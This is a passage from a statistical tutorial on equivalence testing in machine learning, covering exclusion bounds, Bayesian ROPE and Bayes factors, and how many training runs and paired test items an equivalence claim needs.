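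*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used a bound to report that language models could not tell when someone had altered their internal activations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model's report gives a stronger sign of alteration in an altered trial than in an unaltered one, so guessing scores 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of trials the result was 50.07%, and the data excluded an advantage of 0.11 percentage points or more at the 5% level. All of these pairs came from two of the eight models tested, and the evidence across all eight consisted of only 508 pairs.

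A bound also accounts only for sampling error, not for choices such as how to treat unreadable answers. Ferrara dropped pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as "no change detected" instead changed a related measure of discrimination by 32 times its original value and reversed its sign.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores change when a newer version replaces a language model that grades research proposals. In two such replacements, scores shifted by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the researchers tested whether giving both versions the same background facts would close the gap. The facts narrowed it by an estimated 0.06, and the data excluded an effect of 0.143 or more. So the facts don't close the whole gap, but they could close nearly half of it. Zhang and Yang treat a different test, with only 33 proposals, as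 inconclusive because its bound of 0.427 is wider than any margin they could defend.

They also explain why none of their bounds establishes equivalence. Every experiment, however weak, has an exclusion bound, so a researcher who adopts that bound as the margin can't fail the test. The three-run team could claim that its models were "equivalent to within 1.1 points", even though its test with a one-point margin was inconclusive. The team can properly say that the data rule out differences of 1.1 points or more, and readers can then compare that figure with their own margins.

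Reporting a bound lets researchers avoid choosing a margin, which Ferrara sees as an advantage, but someone still has to judge whether the bound is small enough. Ferrara argues that it is, because no monitoring system could use a signal that sorts one extra case in a thousand correctly. This is an argument about the smallest effect of interest, and it is persuasive because any plausible margin would be far wider than the bound.

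### How small losses add up

Small losses can add up even when each one passes its test, as with the repeated non-inferiority tests described earlier. Five losses of 0.9 points, each within a one-point margin, add up to 4.5 points. Comparing each new version with the original will reveal the total loss, but by then the team may have to work out which changes to undo.

It can avoid this by deciding in advance how much it is willing to lose in total. Splitting one point equally among five changes leaves a margin of 0.2 points for each. The number of runs a test needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so each of those tests would take about 25 times as many runs as a test with a one-point margin. Making all five changes and testing the result once against the original usually takes fewer runs.

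Percentage tolerances compound in the same way. If five successive versions each keep 99% of the previous score, the last has 95.1% of the original score. MLPerf avoids this by comparing every submission for a given model with the same reference.

Exclusion bounds also fail to rule out small gains that accumulate, as Zhang and Yang point out. In one experiment, they revised proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback, to test whether this raised other judges' scores more than ordinary revision did. They could exclude an extra gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more. An automated research system that repeats the process could gain 0.2 standard deviations each time without contradicting that result, adding up to a full standard deviation after five repetitions.

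## Bayesian evidence for no meaningful difference

An equivalence test does not give the probability that two systems are equivalent, which is usually what people who run one want to know. Bayesian methods do, but they need a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible difference is before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards.

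Researchers use two Bayesian methods to argue for no difference. Some calculate the posterior probability that the difference lies within the margin. Others calculate a Bayes factor, which compares the hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero with the hypothesis that it isn't. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions on the same data.

### The probability that the difference is within the margin

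Bayesian statisticians call the range from −δ to +δ the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. In the running example, the team saw a drop of 0.3 points with three runs per model, and its margin δ is one point. If the team uses a flat prior, under which every difference is equally plausible beforehand, and assumes that both models' scores have the same variance, the posterior is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, centered on −0.3 with a scale of 0.38. About 7% of it lies below −1 and about 1% above +1, which leaves about 92% inside the region. Using Welch's degrees of freedom gives 91%. With ten runs per model and the same averages and spreads, more than 99% lies inside.

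The 7% and 1% are also the two p-values from TOST, because the prior is flat. TOST requires each tail to be below 5%. Requiring a posterior probability above 0.95 is slightly stricter, since the two tails together must be below 5%. With a flat prior, the two rules can disagree only when the posterior probability is between 0.90 and 0.95.

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed an even stricter rule, which he explains in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*. The researcher finds the 95% highest-density interval, which is normally the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior. If it lies entirely inside the region, the systems count as equivalent. If it lies entirely outside, they count as different, and if it overlaps the edge, the researcher withholds judgment. In the example, TOST would pass with four runs per model and Kruschke's rule with five, only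 because the two methods use intervals of different widths. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out that they give identical verdicts with a flat prior and intervals of the same width. It adds that no error rate dictates the choice of 95%, and cites a statistician who recommends 67%, 89% and 97%.

Kruschke's rule can also give different answers for the same data depending on the scale used. *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a fictional hamster that identifies safe cheese in 32 of 47 trials. Its owners count any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing. The highest-density interval for the success rate runs from 54% to 80%, so they conclude that the hamster has some skill. If they express the same results as odds, the interval overlaps the range that counts as guessing,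 and they have to withhold judgment. Language-model researchers could run into this problem when they switch between loss and perplexity, which is the exponential of loss. The posterior probability inside the guessing range is about 0.02 on either scale, so Etz and colleagues recommend using that probability directly, or an interval that cuts off 2.5% in each tail.

### Comparing classifiers

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) brought this approach to machine learning. It treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their average accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and draws a conclusion when its posterior probability exceeds 0.95. That threshold follows if a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as no conclusion. If it were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 0.80.

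Their method deals with a problem in cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into ten parts (folds), train on nine and test on the tenth, and rotate until they have tested on every part. Repeating this ten times with new splits gives 100 differences in accuracy between two classifiers. These differences aren't independent, because the training sets overlap heavily. Nobody can estimate the resulting correlation without bias from the results themselves, so Benavoli and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb that sets it to ρ, the share of the data in each test set. For n differences with average x̄ and standard deviation s, a flat prior then gives a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centered on x̄, with scale

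s · √(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the scale is 0.35s, compared with 0.1s if the results were independent. No number of repetitions could bring it below 0.33s, because new splits of the same data add little information.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers on 54 datasets, which gave 540 pairwise comparisons. An ordinary significance test found no significant difference in 341 of them. Only 74 of those, or 22%, had a posterior probability of equivalence above 0.95, and 40 of the 74 came from a single pair of nearly identical decision-tree methods. Without that pair, the share falls to 12%. On one small dataset, two classifiers differed by 5.6 points with p = 0.30, and the probability that they were practically equivalent was 0.09.

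Benavoli and colleagues offer two further methods for comparing classifiers across datasets, both of which estimate what would happen on a new dataset. For one pair of classifiers, a method that uses only the average difference on each dataset gave a probability of 0.03 that the two were practically equivalent and 0.91 that one was better. A hierarchical model, which also uses the scatter within each dataset, gave 0.51 for equivalence and 0.46 for that classifier being better. The researchers prefer the hierarchical model because it uses more of the data. The disagreement shows that a posterior probability can depend heavily on the statistical model as well as on the prior.

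### How recent papers use it

Papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the region of practical equivalence with varying care. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reimplemented 19 methods for combining different kinds of input, such as X-rays and laboratory results. They compared these methods with a simple baseline on nine datasets, using Benavoli's hierarchical approach with a region of ±1%. The two strongest methods each had a 0.67 probability of being equivalent to the baseline, which they describe as support for practical equivalence. Under the 0.95 rule, both comparisons are undecided, and one of the two methods still had a 0.30 probability of beating the baseline by more than 1%. Their main conclusion, that the complex methods do not *reliably* outperform the baseline, needs less evidence and fits these numbers better.

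*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tests whether explanations written by a language model help judges more than placebo explanations do. Only 43.1% of the posterior lay inside the region of practical equivalence. The paper acknowledges that this is too little to establish equivalence but calls the result "consistent with no meaningful difference". The result is at least as consistent with a meaningful difference, since 56.9% of the posterior lay outside the region.

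*SELU* (2025), a benchmark of language models on software-engineering text, sets the region of practical equivalence at ±0.1 times the observed effect size. The effect size is the difference between two models' average scores divided by their standard deviation, so the region widens as the averages move apart and has zero width when they are equal. A fixed margin would avoid both problems.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares ways of finding and changing features inside language models. It uses a fixed region of 0.01 and leaves a comparison unresolved unless one verdict has a probability above 0.95. It treats each combination of model and task as one observation, so thousands of examples from the same model do not count as independent evidence. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses the region to check fitted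 models of behavior. It accepts that a model reproduces a statistic, such as how often players switch their choice, if more than 97.5% of simulated averages fall within 0.05 of the observed average.

### The Bayes factor for exactly zero

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose one hypothesis is that the true difference is exactly zero. The observed difference d should then follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation SE. The rival hypothesis might be that the true difference itself comes from a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ. Under that hypothesis, d has a variance of τ² + SE². Dividing the first probability density by the second, at the observed value of d, gives

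BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/SE²) · exp[−(z²/2) · τ²/(τ² + SE²)],

where z = d/SE. A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if the difference is zero as they are under the rival hypothesis. By a common convention, values above 3 count as substantial evidence for zero, values below 1/3 as substantial evidence for the rival, and anything in between as weak.

With ten runs per model, d is −0.3 and SE is 0.21, so z² is about 2.0. If τ is 1 point, the square root is about 4.9 and the exponential about 0.38, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.8. If τ is 10 points, the square root rises to about 48, the exponential barely changes, and the Bayes factor is about 17. Changing τ alone therefore turns the same twenty scores from weak evidence for no difference into strong evidence.

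The Bayes factor favors zero because a rival hypothesis with τ = 10 spreads its predictions over a wide range. It gives only an 8% chance to a true difference of less than a point, so it assigns little probability to a small observed difference. Once τ is much larger than SE, the Bayes factor is roughly (τ/SE) · exp(−z²/2), which grows in proportion to τ without limit. Anyone can therefore obtain strong evidence for no effect by making the rival hypothesis vague enough.

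Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, replies that the prior should represent the effect the rival theory predicts. One of his examples tests whether imagining a golf swing improves it. Imagining the swing is unlikely to help more than practicing it for the same time, so the measured benefit of real practice sets an upper limit on the predicted effect. Dienes regards this as an advantage over equivalence testing, because researchers can often say roughly how large an effect a theory predicts even when they can't name the smallest effect that would matter.

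In the running example, suppose the component's inventors had reported that it adds about two points. The rival hypothesis should then predict a loss when the team removes it. A half-normal prior with a scale of 2, which allows only losses, gives a Bayes factor of about 1.9 with ten runs. A τ of 10 would make sense only if someone had claimed that the component added around ten points. *Learning Faces*, a psychology paper, used a default prior centered on small effects, even though effects in its field were often large, because assuming large effects would have made it too easy to find evidence for no effect. Reporting the Bayes factor for several prior widths shows readers how much the result depends on this choice.

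Benavoli and colleagues object to testing for a difference of exactly zero, because no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy. The objection is weaker where a theory predicts a difference of zero. For example, if a language model has no access to its own activations, its reports about whether someone has altered them should be no better than guessing.

### Where the methods disagree

The table shows the running example with different numbers of runs and the same averages and spreads.

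| Runs per model | TOST verdict | Probability within ±1 point | Bayes factor for zero, τ = 1 | Bayes factor for zero, τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Undecided | 0.92 | 2.1 | 19 |
| 10 | Equivalent | > 0.99 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 30 | Different and equivalent | > 0.99 | 0.4 | 3.8 |

With 30 runs, the difference is almost certainly smaller than a point, yet the Bayes factor with τ = 1 slightly favors a nonzero difference. Both results are reasonable, because a loss of 0.3 points is within the margin but is not zero. With 100 runs and the same averages, the Bayes factor would favor a real difference by more than 1,000 to 1, and an engineer with a one-point margin could still remove the component. At 30 runs, the ordinary significance test rejects zero (p ≈ 0.02), while the Bayes factor of 3.8 in the last column supports it. Statisticians call this conflict Lindley's paradox.

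TOST limits the chance of declaring equivalence when the true difference is at least as large as the margin, whereas a posterior probability does not guarantee such a limit. Posterior probabilities are correct on average if the prior matches the distribution of differences that such changes cause. Under a similar condition, choosing between hypotheses by their Bayes factor minimizes the average loss from errors.

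Researchers can include the margin in a Bayes factor by comparing the hypothesis that the difference is inside the margin with the hypothesis that it is outside. This Bayes factor is the posterior odds of being inside divided by the prior odds. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) uses this relationship to calculate Bayes factors from the output of standard Bayesian software. The result still depends heavily on the prior. With three runs and τ = 10, the probability of being inside rises from 0.08 to about 0.92, a Bayes factor of roughly 125, although TOST can't rule out a loss of a full point.

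An earlier simulation study had recommended Bayes factors of this kind because TOST and Kruschke's rule seldom detected equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations after adjusting each Bayesian method so that it wrongly declared equivalence 5% of the time when the true difference equaled the margin. The Bayes factor then lost its advantage, with almost the same power as Kruschke's rule and a frequentist test that is somewhat more powerful than TOST in small samples. Keeping the error rate at 5% required Bayes factor thresholds from 4.0 to 196.2, depending on the margin, the sample size and the width of the prior. With the usual threshold of 3, the Bayes factor had detected equivalence more often partly because it allowed more false claims.

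None of these methods can give a firm answer from three runs on its own. The example remains undecided with a flat prior and with the Bayes factor at τ = 1. The 19 in the table comes from an implausible rival hypothesis, and the formula also treats the standard error as known, which is a poor assumption with so few runs.

If many earlier experiments had shown that removing similar components rarely matters, the team could justify a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of half a point. The three runs would then give a probability above 0.99 that the difference is within the margin. But that prior already puts 95% of its probability within one point of zero, so the team could have declared equivalence before training any models.

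## How many training runs an equivalence claim needs

The number of training runs an equivalence claim needs depends on whether the claim is about two trained models or two training methods. Comparing a released model with a compressed copy involves two fixed models. Only the choice of test items is random, so one copy of each model is enough. A claim that removing a layer from the training recipe makes no difference also covers models that nobody has trained yet, so one run of each recipe can't support it.

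*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* identifies this mistake in its own reasoning. Its earlier argument was that recipe A scored x and recipe B scored y, so B was worse. That assumes a second run of A would score x again, which had never been checked.

Each run should also repeat every random step in the methods being compared. MultiBERTs is a public collection of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed and then fine-tuned several times. Knopov and Shvai estimate that the pretraining seed accounts for 38% of the variance in scores on two tasks and 13% on a third, and that fine-tuning accounts for the rest. A team that fine-tunes one pretrained copy many times does not measure the variance from pretraining, so its result holds only for models built on that copy.

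### Variance between runs and between items

Suppose each run takes its own random sample of test items. The variance of a run's score is then

τ² = σ² + v,

where σ² is the variance in true quality between runs and v is the variance from the choice of items. (In the previous section τ was the width of a prior. Here τ² is the per-run variance.) For a model with accuracy p on m items, v = p(1 − p)/m, so a larger test set shrinks v but leaves σ² alone. Averaging over n runs divides both by n.

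If true accuracy averages 72% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, τ is about 1.5 points with 1,000 items, 0.67 with 10,000 and 0.50 with a million.

All the runs usually take the same test, so items that are hard for every run lower all the scores, and this effect cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other. The right τ² is the variance the team observes between runs on that test, which already includes any item noise that doesn't cancel. Adding v again can badly inflate the estimate. On SST-2, the film-review task, all 25 MultiBERTs models got the same 82% of items right, so their scores varied less than the formula for v suggests. Knopov and Shvai calculate that adding v would raise the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20.

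A result from a shared test applies only to that test. If one method happens to suit those questions, more runs won't reveal it. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs of game-playing agent over 30 shared seeds, makes the same point about game maps. Differences in difficulty between maps cancel when every agent plays the same maps, but they matter for any claim about new maps.

The share of variation that comes from real differences between runs differs greatly from one setting to another. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimates that it would have been only 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test set beat the average by only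 0.02 points on the other half. For models like these, a larger test set would remove most of the variation.

A larger test set would have helped little with BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT that is unstable in fine-tuning. The standard deviation between runs was 2.24 points on the test set, and an estimated 2.08 would have remained with unlimited test items. Jordan also found much more variation in true quality between runs when training stopped early, and when the test images differed in kind from the training images.

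### From a margin to a number of runs

With n runs of each method and the same per-run variance for both, the standard error of the difference is SE = √(2τ²/n). Let z(q) be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. For a test with error rate α, the team declares equivalence if the observed difference d satisfies

−δ + z(1 − α)·SE < d < δ − z(1 − α)·SE.

If the methods are truly identical, d is centered on zero and this happens with probability

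2Φ(δ/SE − z(1 − α)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Setting this to the target power π gives

δ/SE = z(1 − α) + z((1 + π)/2).

Substituting for SE and solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n ≥ 2τ² [z(1 − α) + z((1 + π)/2)]² / δ².

For a 5% error rate and 80% power, the two quantiles are z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.90) = 1.282, so n must be at least 17.1 × τ²/δ².

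An equivalence test on two identical methods can fail because d comes out too high or too low, so the 20% chance of failure is split evenly between the two tails and the second quantile is z(0.90). The formula for detecting a difference uses z(π) instead, which is z(0.80) = 0.842. An experiment looking for a true difference of δ fails essentially only when the observed difference is too close to zero, so the whole 20% is in one tail. A team that used z(0.80) for an equivalence test by mistake would plan for 12.4 × τ²/δ² runs and have 60% power instead of 80%. That smaller number of runs is correct for non-inferiority, where only a low result causes failure.

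The normal quantiles are slightly too small when the team estimates τ from few runs. Knopov and Shvai replace them with t quantiles with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom and increase n until the power is high enough. They don't trust the result below five runs per method, so they advise using at least five.

In the running example with three runs per model, τ is about 0.47 points. The corrected formula gives 5 runs per model for a one-point margin and 16 for a half-point margin.

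These numbers assume that the component does nothing at all. If removing it really costs some amount |Δ|, the estimate starts out closer to one edge of the margin, and that edge decides nearly everything. The requirement is then roughly

n ≈ 2τ² [z(1 − α) + z(π)]² / (δ − |Δ|)²,

which grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. For a true loss of 0.3 points, the example needs 7 runs instead of 5.

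### Two runs per method

A failed equivalence test led Knopov and Shvai to write their paper, and it shows how much the number of runs matters. Knopov had compared two ways of training joint energy-based models, which classify images and score how typical each image is of the training data. AUROC measured how well the models told familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Here it is the probability that a model scores a random unfamiliar image as less typical than a random familiar one.

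The averages differed by 0.0056, the margin was 0.01 and the per-run standard deviation was about 0.008. In simulations of two identical methods with that much variation and two runs each, the test showed equivalence about 3% of the time. It did so only when each method's runs happened to land unusually close together, which made the noise look smaller than it was.

For 80% power, the formula gives 12 runs per method if the two methods are identical. If the observed gap of 0.0056 is real, 12 runs would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. The number of runs depends just as much on the margin. With identical methods, a margin of 0.005 needs 45 runs and a margin of 0.02 needs 5. A bigger test set would have reduced the number only slightly, because item noise was only 14% of the variance. Removing that noise entirely would have cut the 12 runs to about 11.

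All of these counts rest on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Knopov and Shvai give an approximate 95% range of 4 to more than 3,500 for the number of runs actually needed. The figure of 12 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is enough to show that two runs were far too few.

### Checks on real training runs

The formula assumes that run averages follow a normal distribution, so Knopov and Shvai tested it on public collections of trained models. One contains 1,000 small networks that differ only in their seed, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The others are the MultiBERTs models on three language tasks.

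| Task | Test items | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method for ±1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1.36 points | 33 |
| RTE | 277 | 6.09 points | 636 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.49 points | 5 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.21 points | 5 (the formula gives 3) |

RTE needs over a hundred times as many runs as MNLI, even though both tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another and the models came from the same training recipe. The main reason is that fine-tuning on RTE is unstable. RTE's very small test set matters less, since the item variance is only about a fifth of the variance between runs. Even a margin of five points would take 27 runs per method, so nobody is likely to show equivalence to within one point on RTE.

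The CIFAR-10 collection is large enough to check the power directly. Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two separate groups of runs and tested them for equivalence. Since all the runs came from the same recipe, the true difference was zero. With 33 runs per group, the test certified equivalence 80% of the time, as the formula predicts. When they shifted one group by exactly the margin, the false certification rate never exceeded 5.5%.

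Knopov and Shvai also compared two optimizers (Adam and SGD) and two activation functions (GELU and tanh) on the same kind of network, with ten runs of each, matched by seed. The average differences were 0.02 and 0.12 points, and both comparisons passed with an equivalence margin of one point. They then checked what a team with a smaller budget would have concluded. Only 2% to 4% of the possible two-pair subsets passed, and only 7% to 9% of the five-pair subsets. So a team with two or three seeds would almost certainly have failed to establish the equivalence found with ten pairs. On MNLI, where runs vary much less, a comparison of two learning rates passed in 28% of the two-pair subsets and 99% of the five-pair subsets.

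Run-to-run variation also differs widely among ordinary image classifiers. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, did 50 training runs for each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset, and found standard deviations from 0.13 to 0.69 points. With a half-point margin, the least variable combination needs the minimum of 5 runs per method and the most variable needs about 34, so no single number of seeds suits every experiment.

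### Sizing from a pilot

A study can fall short of its target power if it deals with the variation in τ by estimating τ from a few pilot runs and putting the estimate into the formula. Knopov and Shvai tried this 5,000 times on the CIFAR-10 collection, each time with a pilot of five runs per method and then as many fresh runs as the formula gave. They aimed for 80% power but got 60% with a margin of one point and 66% with a margin of 1.73 points.

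About two-thirds of the pilots gave too low an estimate of the number of runs needed. One reason is that variance estimates from any small pilot are skewed, with most slightly too low and a few much too high. The high estimates lead to extra runs, but these don't make up for the power lost to the low estimates, because an experiment that already has 95% power gains very little from more runs. In simulations with normally distributed scores, this alone reduced power to about 70%.

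The rest of the shortfall came from the collection's few very bad runs, which raise the true variance. A pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

The remedy is to use a cautiously high estimate of the variance in the formula. Knopov and Shvai use an upper 80% confidence bound, which would exceed the true variance in 80% of pilots if scores were normally distributed. With ten pilot runs, this means multiplying the estimated variance by about 1.74. Power rose to 78% with the one-point margin and 80% with the wider one. With the one-point margin, the average number of runs, counting both methods and the pilot, rose from 77 to 121. A team that knew the true variance would have needed 66.

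Because the pilot in the three-run example is small, its six runs give a multiplier of about 2.4, which raises the requirement from 5 runs per model to about 11. The team should leave the pilot runs out of the final test. Reusing them makes the number of runs depend on the data being tested, so the usual 5% error rate is no longer guaranteed.

A simpler option is to fix a rule for adding seeds before training starts. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, registered a plan to train three seeds per condition, or five if paired differences in the pilot had a standard deviation of 2 points or more. The pilot standard deviation was 1.14 points, so the study used three seeds. Such a rule prevents a researcher from adding seeds until the result looks right, but it doesn't guarantee any particular power.

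### Sharing seeds and data order

When runs are expensive, teams often try to get more out of each one by giving both methods the same seeds. If the scores of matched runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference becomes

2τ²(1 − ρ)/n.

Pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference when the correlation ρ between paired runs is 0.5, leaves it unchanged when ρ is zero and increases it when ρ is negative. But the paired test has only n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 2(n − 1), which widens the interval. With three pairs, pairing therefore helps only if ρ is above about 0.47, and with ten pairs only if it is above about 0.1.

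*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) reports very large gains from pairing seeds in a simulated economy where a government learns its own tax policy. Across 22 shared seeds, results with and without a basic income had correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. For output per head in one version of the experiment, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one. This is probably because the seed determines which of a few broad policies the government settles on, with or without the basic income.

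*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* provides an encouraging example from language-model training. Across three seeds, the baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points, while the gain from the new method was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But three pairs of runs are too few to estimate precisely the correlation between the baseline's scores and the new method's.

Other results suggest that a shared seed often controls very little. The correlation that Knopov and Shvai found was negative for the two optimizers and −0.44 for the two activation functions. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that the optimizer comparison would need 18 matched pairs, or 14 runs per method with separate seeds, and the activation function comparison would need 14 pairs, or 10 runs per method. With only ten pairs the negative values may be chance, but there is no sign that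 matching helped.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) held every source of randomness fixed and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. Performance varied roughly as much as it does with a new seed. Changing an optimizer or removing a layer disturbs training far more, so runs with and without such a change soon have little in common beyond their seed number.

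Fixing only part of the randomness has the same weakness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 for 300-million-parameter language models when both the starting weights and the data order vary. The standard deviation was 0.0076 with the data order fixed and 0.0072 with the starting weights fixed. Neither restriction removed much of the variation, and the differences among the three figures mean little because each comes from only five models. Allen-Zhu also found that benchmark scores still swung widely when the data order was fixed.

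Sharing works better when the shared element has a lasting effect on both runs, as a pretrained checkpoint or the split between training and test data does. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends drawing a new split for each pair of runs and using it for both methods. This requires no extra training. The team should still plan for ρ = 0 unless a pilot shows otherwise.

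Training logs may also reduce the number of runs needed. If a run's early validation loss predicts its final score, a team can subtract the predictable part of the variation. Huang tried this on nine comparisons. With 50 runs per model, the intervals became about 4% narrower on average, roughly the effect of adding 8% more runs. With ten runs per model, where the method is most needed, all nine intervals became wider because the adjustment itself has to be estimated.

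### When one run costs millions

Training a frontier language model 33 times to check a layer is impractical, and repeated training is expensive even at 1.3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu saw scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, vary by up to 4 points between seeds. If that is the range over eight runs, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, and showing equivalence to within one point would take around 35 runs per architecture.

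Researchers who can't repeat a large training run usually use a smaller model instead. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that small models solve the statistical problem, since a team can train as many as it needs, but leave open whether the result carries over to the large model. Answering that question requires training at the larger scale, however many small models the team has trained.

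The evidence on whether small models predict large ones is mixed, and most of it concerns rankings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) finds that small models trained with low learning rates rank datasets almost as larger models do (rank correlations above 0.90). Those rankings are based on loss, which tends to change smoothly with scale. On reasoning benchmarks, *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that results from smaller models are much noisier and sometimes point in the wrong direction. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) finds that small models best predicted the order of larger ones on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise.

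A correct ranking isn't enough to show equivalence, because it doesn't limit the size of the gap. A change that lowers the score by 0.2 points in a small model and 2 points in a large one doesn't alter the ranking. Differences can also shrink with size. *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) found a clear winner between two settings at 5.5 million parameters, but called them "statistically indistinguishable" over three seeds at 123 million. A team relying on small models should test for equivalence at several sizes, check whether the difference grows, and name the sizes in its claim.

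A team with only one large run can also use it to judge which benchmarks are noisy. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten varying the starting weights and ten varying the data order. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run also tended to vary most between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoints from one run can't replace separate runs, because they share the same starting weights and data order, but they can help a team avoid benchmarks that are too noisy to show equivalence.

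If the team has only one large run of each method, it can still report an exclusion bound, provided it has a trustworthy estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation τ from similar runs. The standard error of the difference is √2·τ, so the 90% interval extends about 2.3τ on either side of the observed difference. If τ is half a point and the two runs score the same, the team can rule out differences of more than about 1.2 points. That may be enough to show that the change isn't disastrous. However, the bound depends entirely on the borrowed τ, which will be too small if the change makes training less stable.

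Without a value of τ, the team can only make a claim about the two models it trained, namely that the one trained without the layer performs within a point of the one trained with it. This is the claim that matters to a company choosing which of the two to release, and the evidence for it comes from test items.

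## How many test items it needs, and why pairing helps

The number of test items a company needs to choose between a model and a compressed copy of it depends mostly on how often the two disagree on individual items.

### The variance of a paired difference

Both models answer the same questions, so the team can compare them item by item. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and d is the compressed model's score minus the original's on each item. So d is −1 if only the original was right, +1 if only the compressed model was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The average of d over all items is the difference in accuracy.

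The variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of the average of d. Since d² is 1 when exactly one model is right and 0 otherwise, its average is the share of items whose correctness changes between the models, in either direction. This share is the churn, so

Var(d) = churn − Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference in accuracy. If Δ is zero, the variance equals the churn. A Δ of two points would subtract only 0.0004, so the standard error over m items is very nearly √(churn/m).

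If the models had answered separate sets of questions, each would have had variance p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and the difference would have had variance 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy. With 10% churn the paired variance is 0.1, so the unpaired formula overstates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, as Kübler and colleagues point out.

Suppose the original model gets 700 of 1,000 items right. The compressed model gets 60 of those wrong but gets 50 others right, for a score of 690. The churn is 11% and the paired standard error is 1.05 points, so the 90% interval for the difference is −2.7 to +0.7 points. The unpaired formula gives −4.4 to +2.4. Only the paired interval fits within a three-point margin, so these answers establish equivalence only if the analysis is paired.

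Pairing helps less when the models are less closely related. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), about half the unpaired variance.

### From churn to a number of items

The earlier formula for training runs carries over, with churn in place of 2τ². For a 5% error rate and 80% power when the two models are equally accurate,

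m ≥ churn × [z(0.95) + z(0.90)]² / δ² ≈ 8.56 × churn / δ².

Singh measured churn in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, using public item-by-item results, and published a table of the items each benchmark would need. The published counts are too low for an equivalence test. Singh's formula uses z(0.80) = 0.842 where it should use z(0.90) = 1.282. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the two calculations with a two-point margin are

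published: 0.140 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² ≈ 2,164 items;

corrected: 0.140 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 2,998 items.

As with training runs, the wrong quantile gives 60% power, not the 80% Singh states, when the two models are equally accurate. Using the correct quantile multiplies every test-item count by (2.927/2.487)², or about 1.39.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items for ±2 points, published | Items for ±2 points, corrected |
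| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.034 | 519 | 719 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.045 | 695 | 962 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.048 | 749 | 1,037 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.077 | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 0.140 | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| All comparisons | 0.120 | 1,855 | 2,570 |

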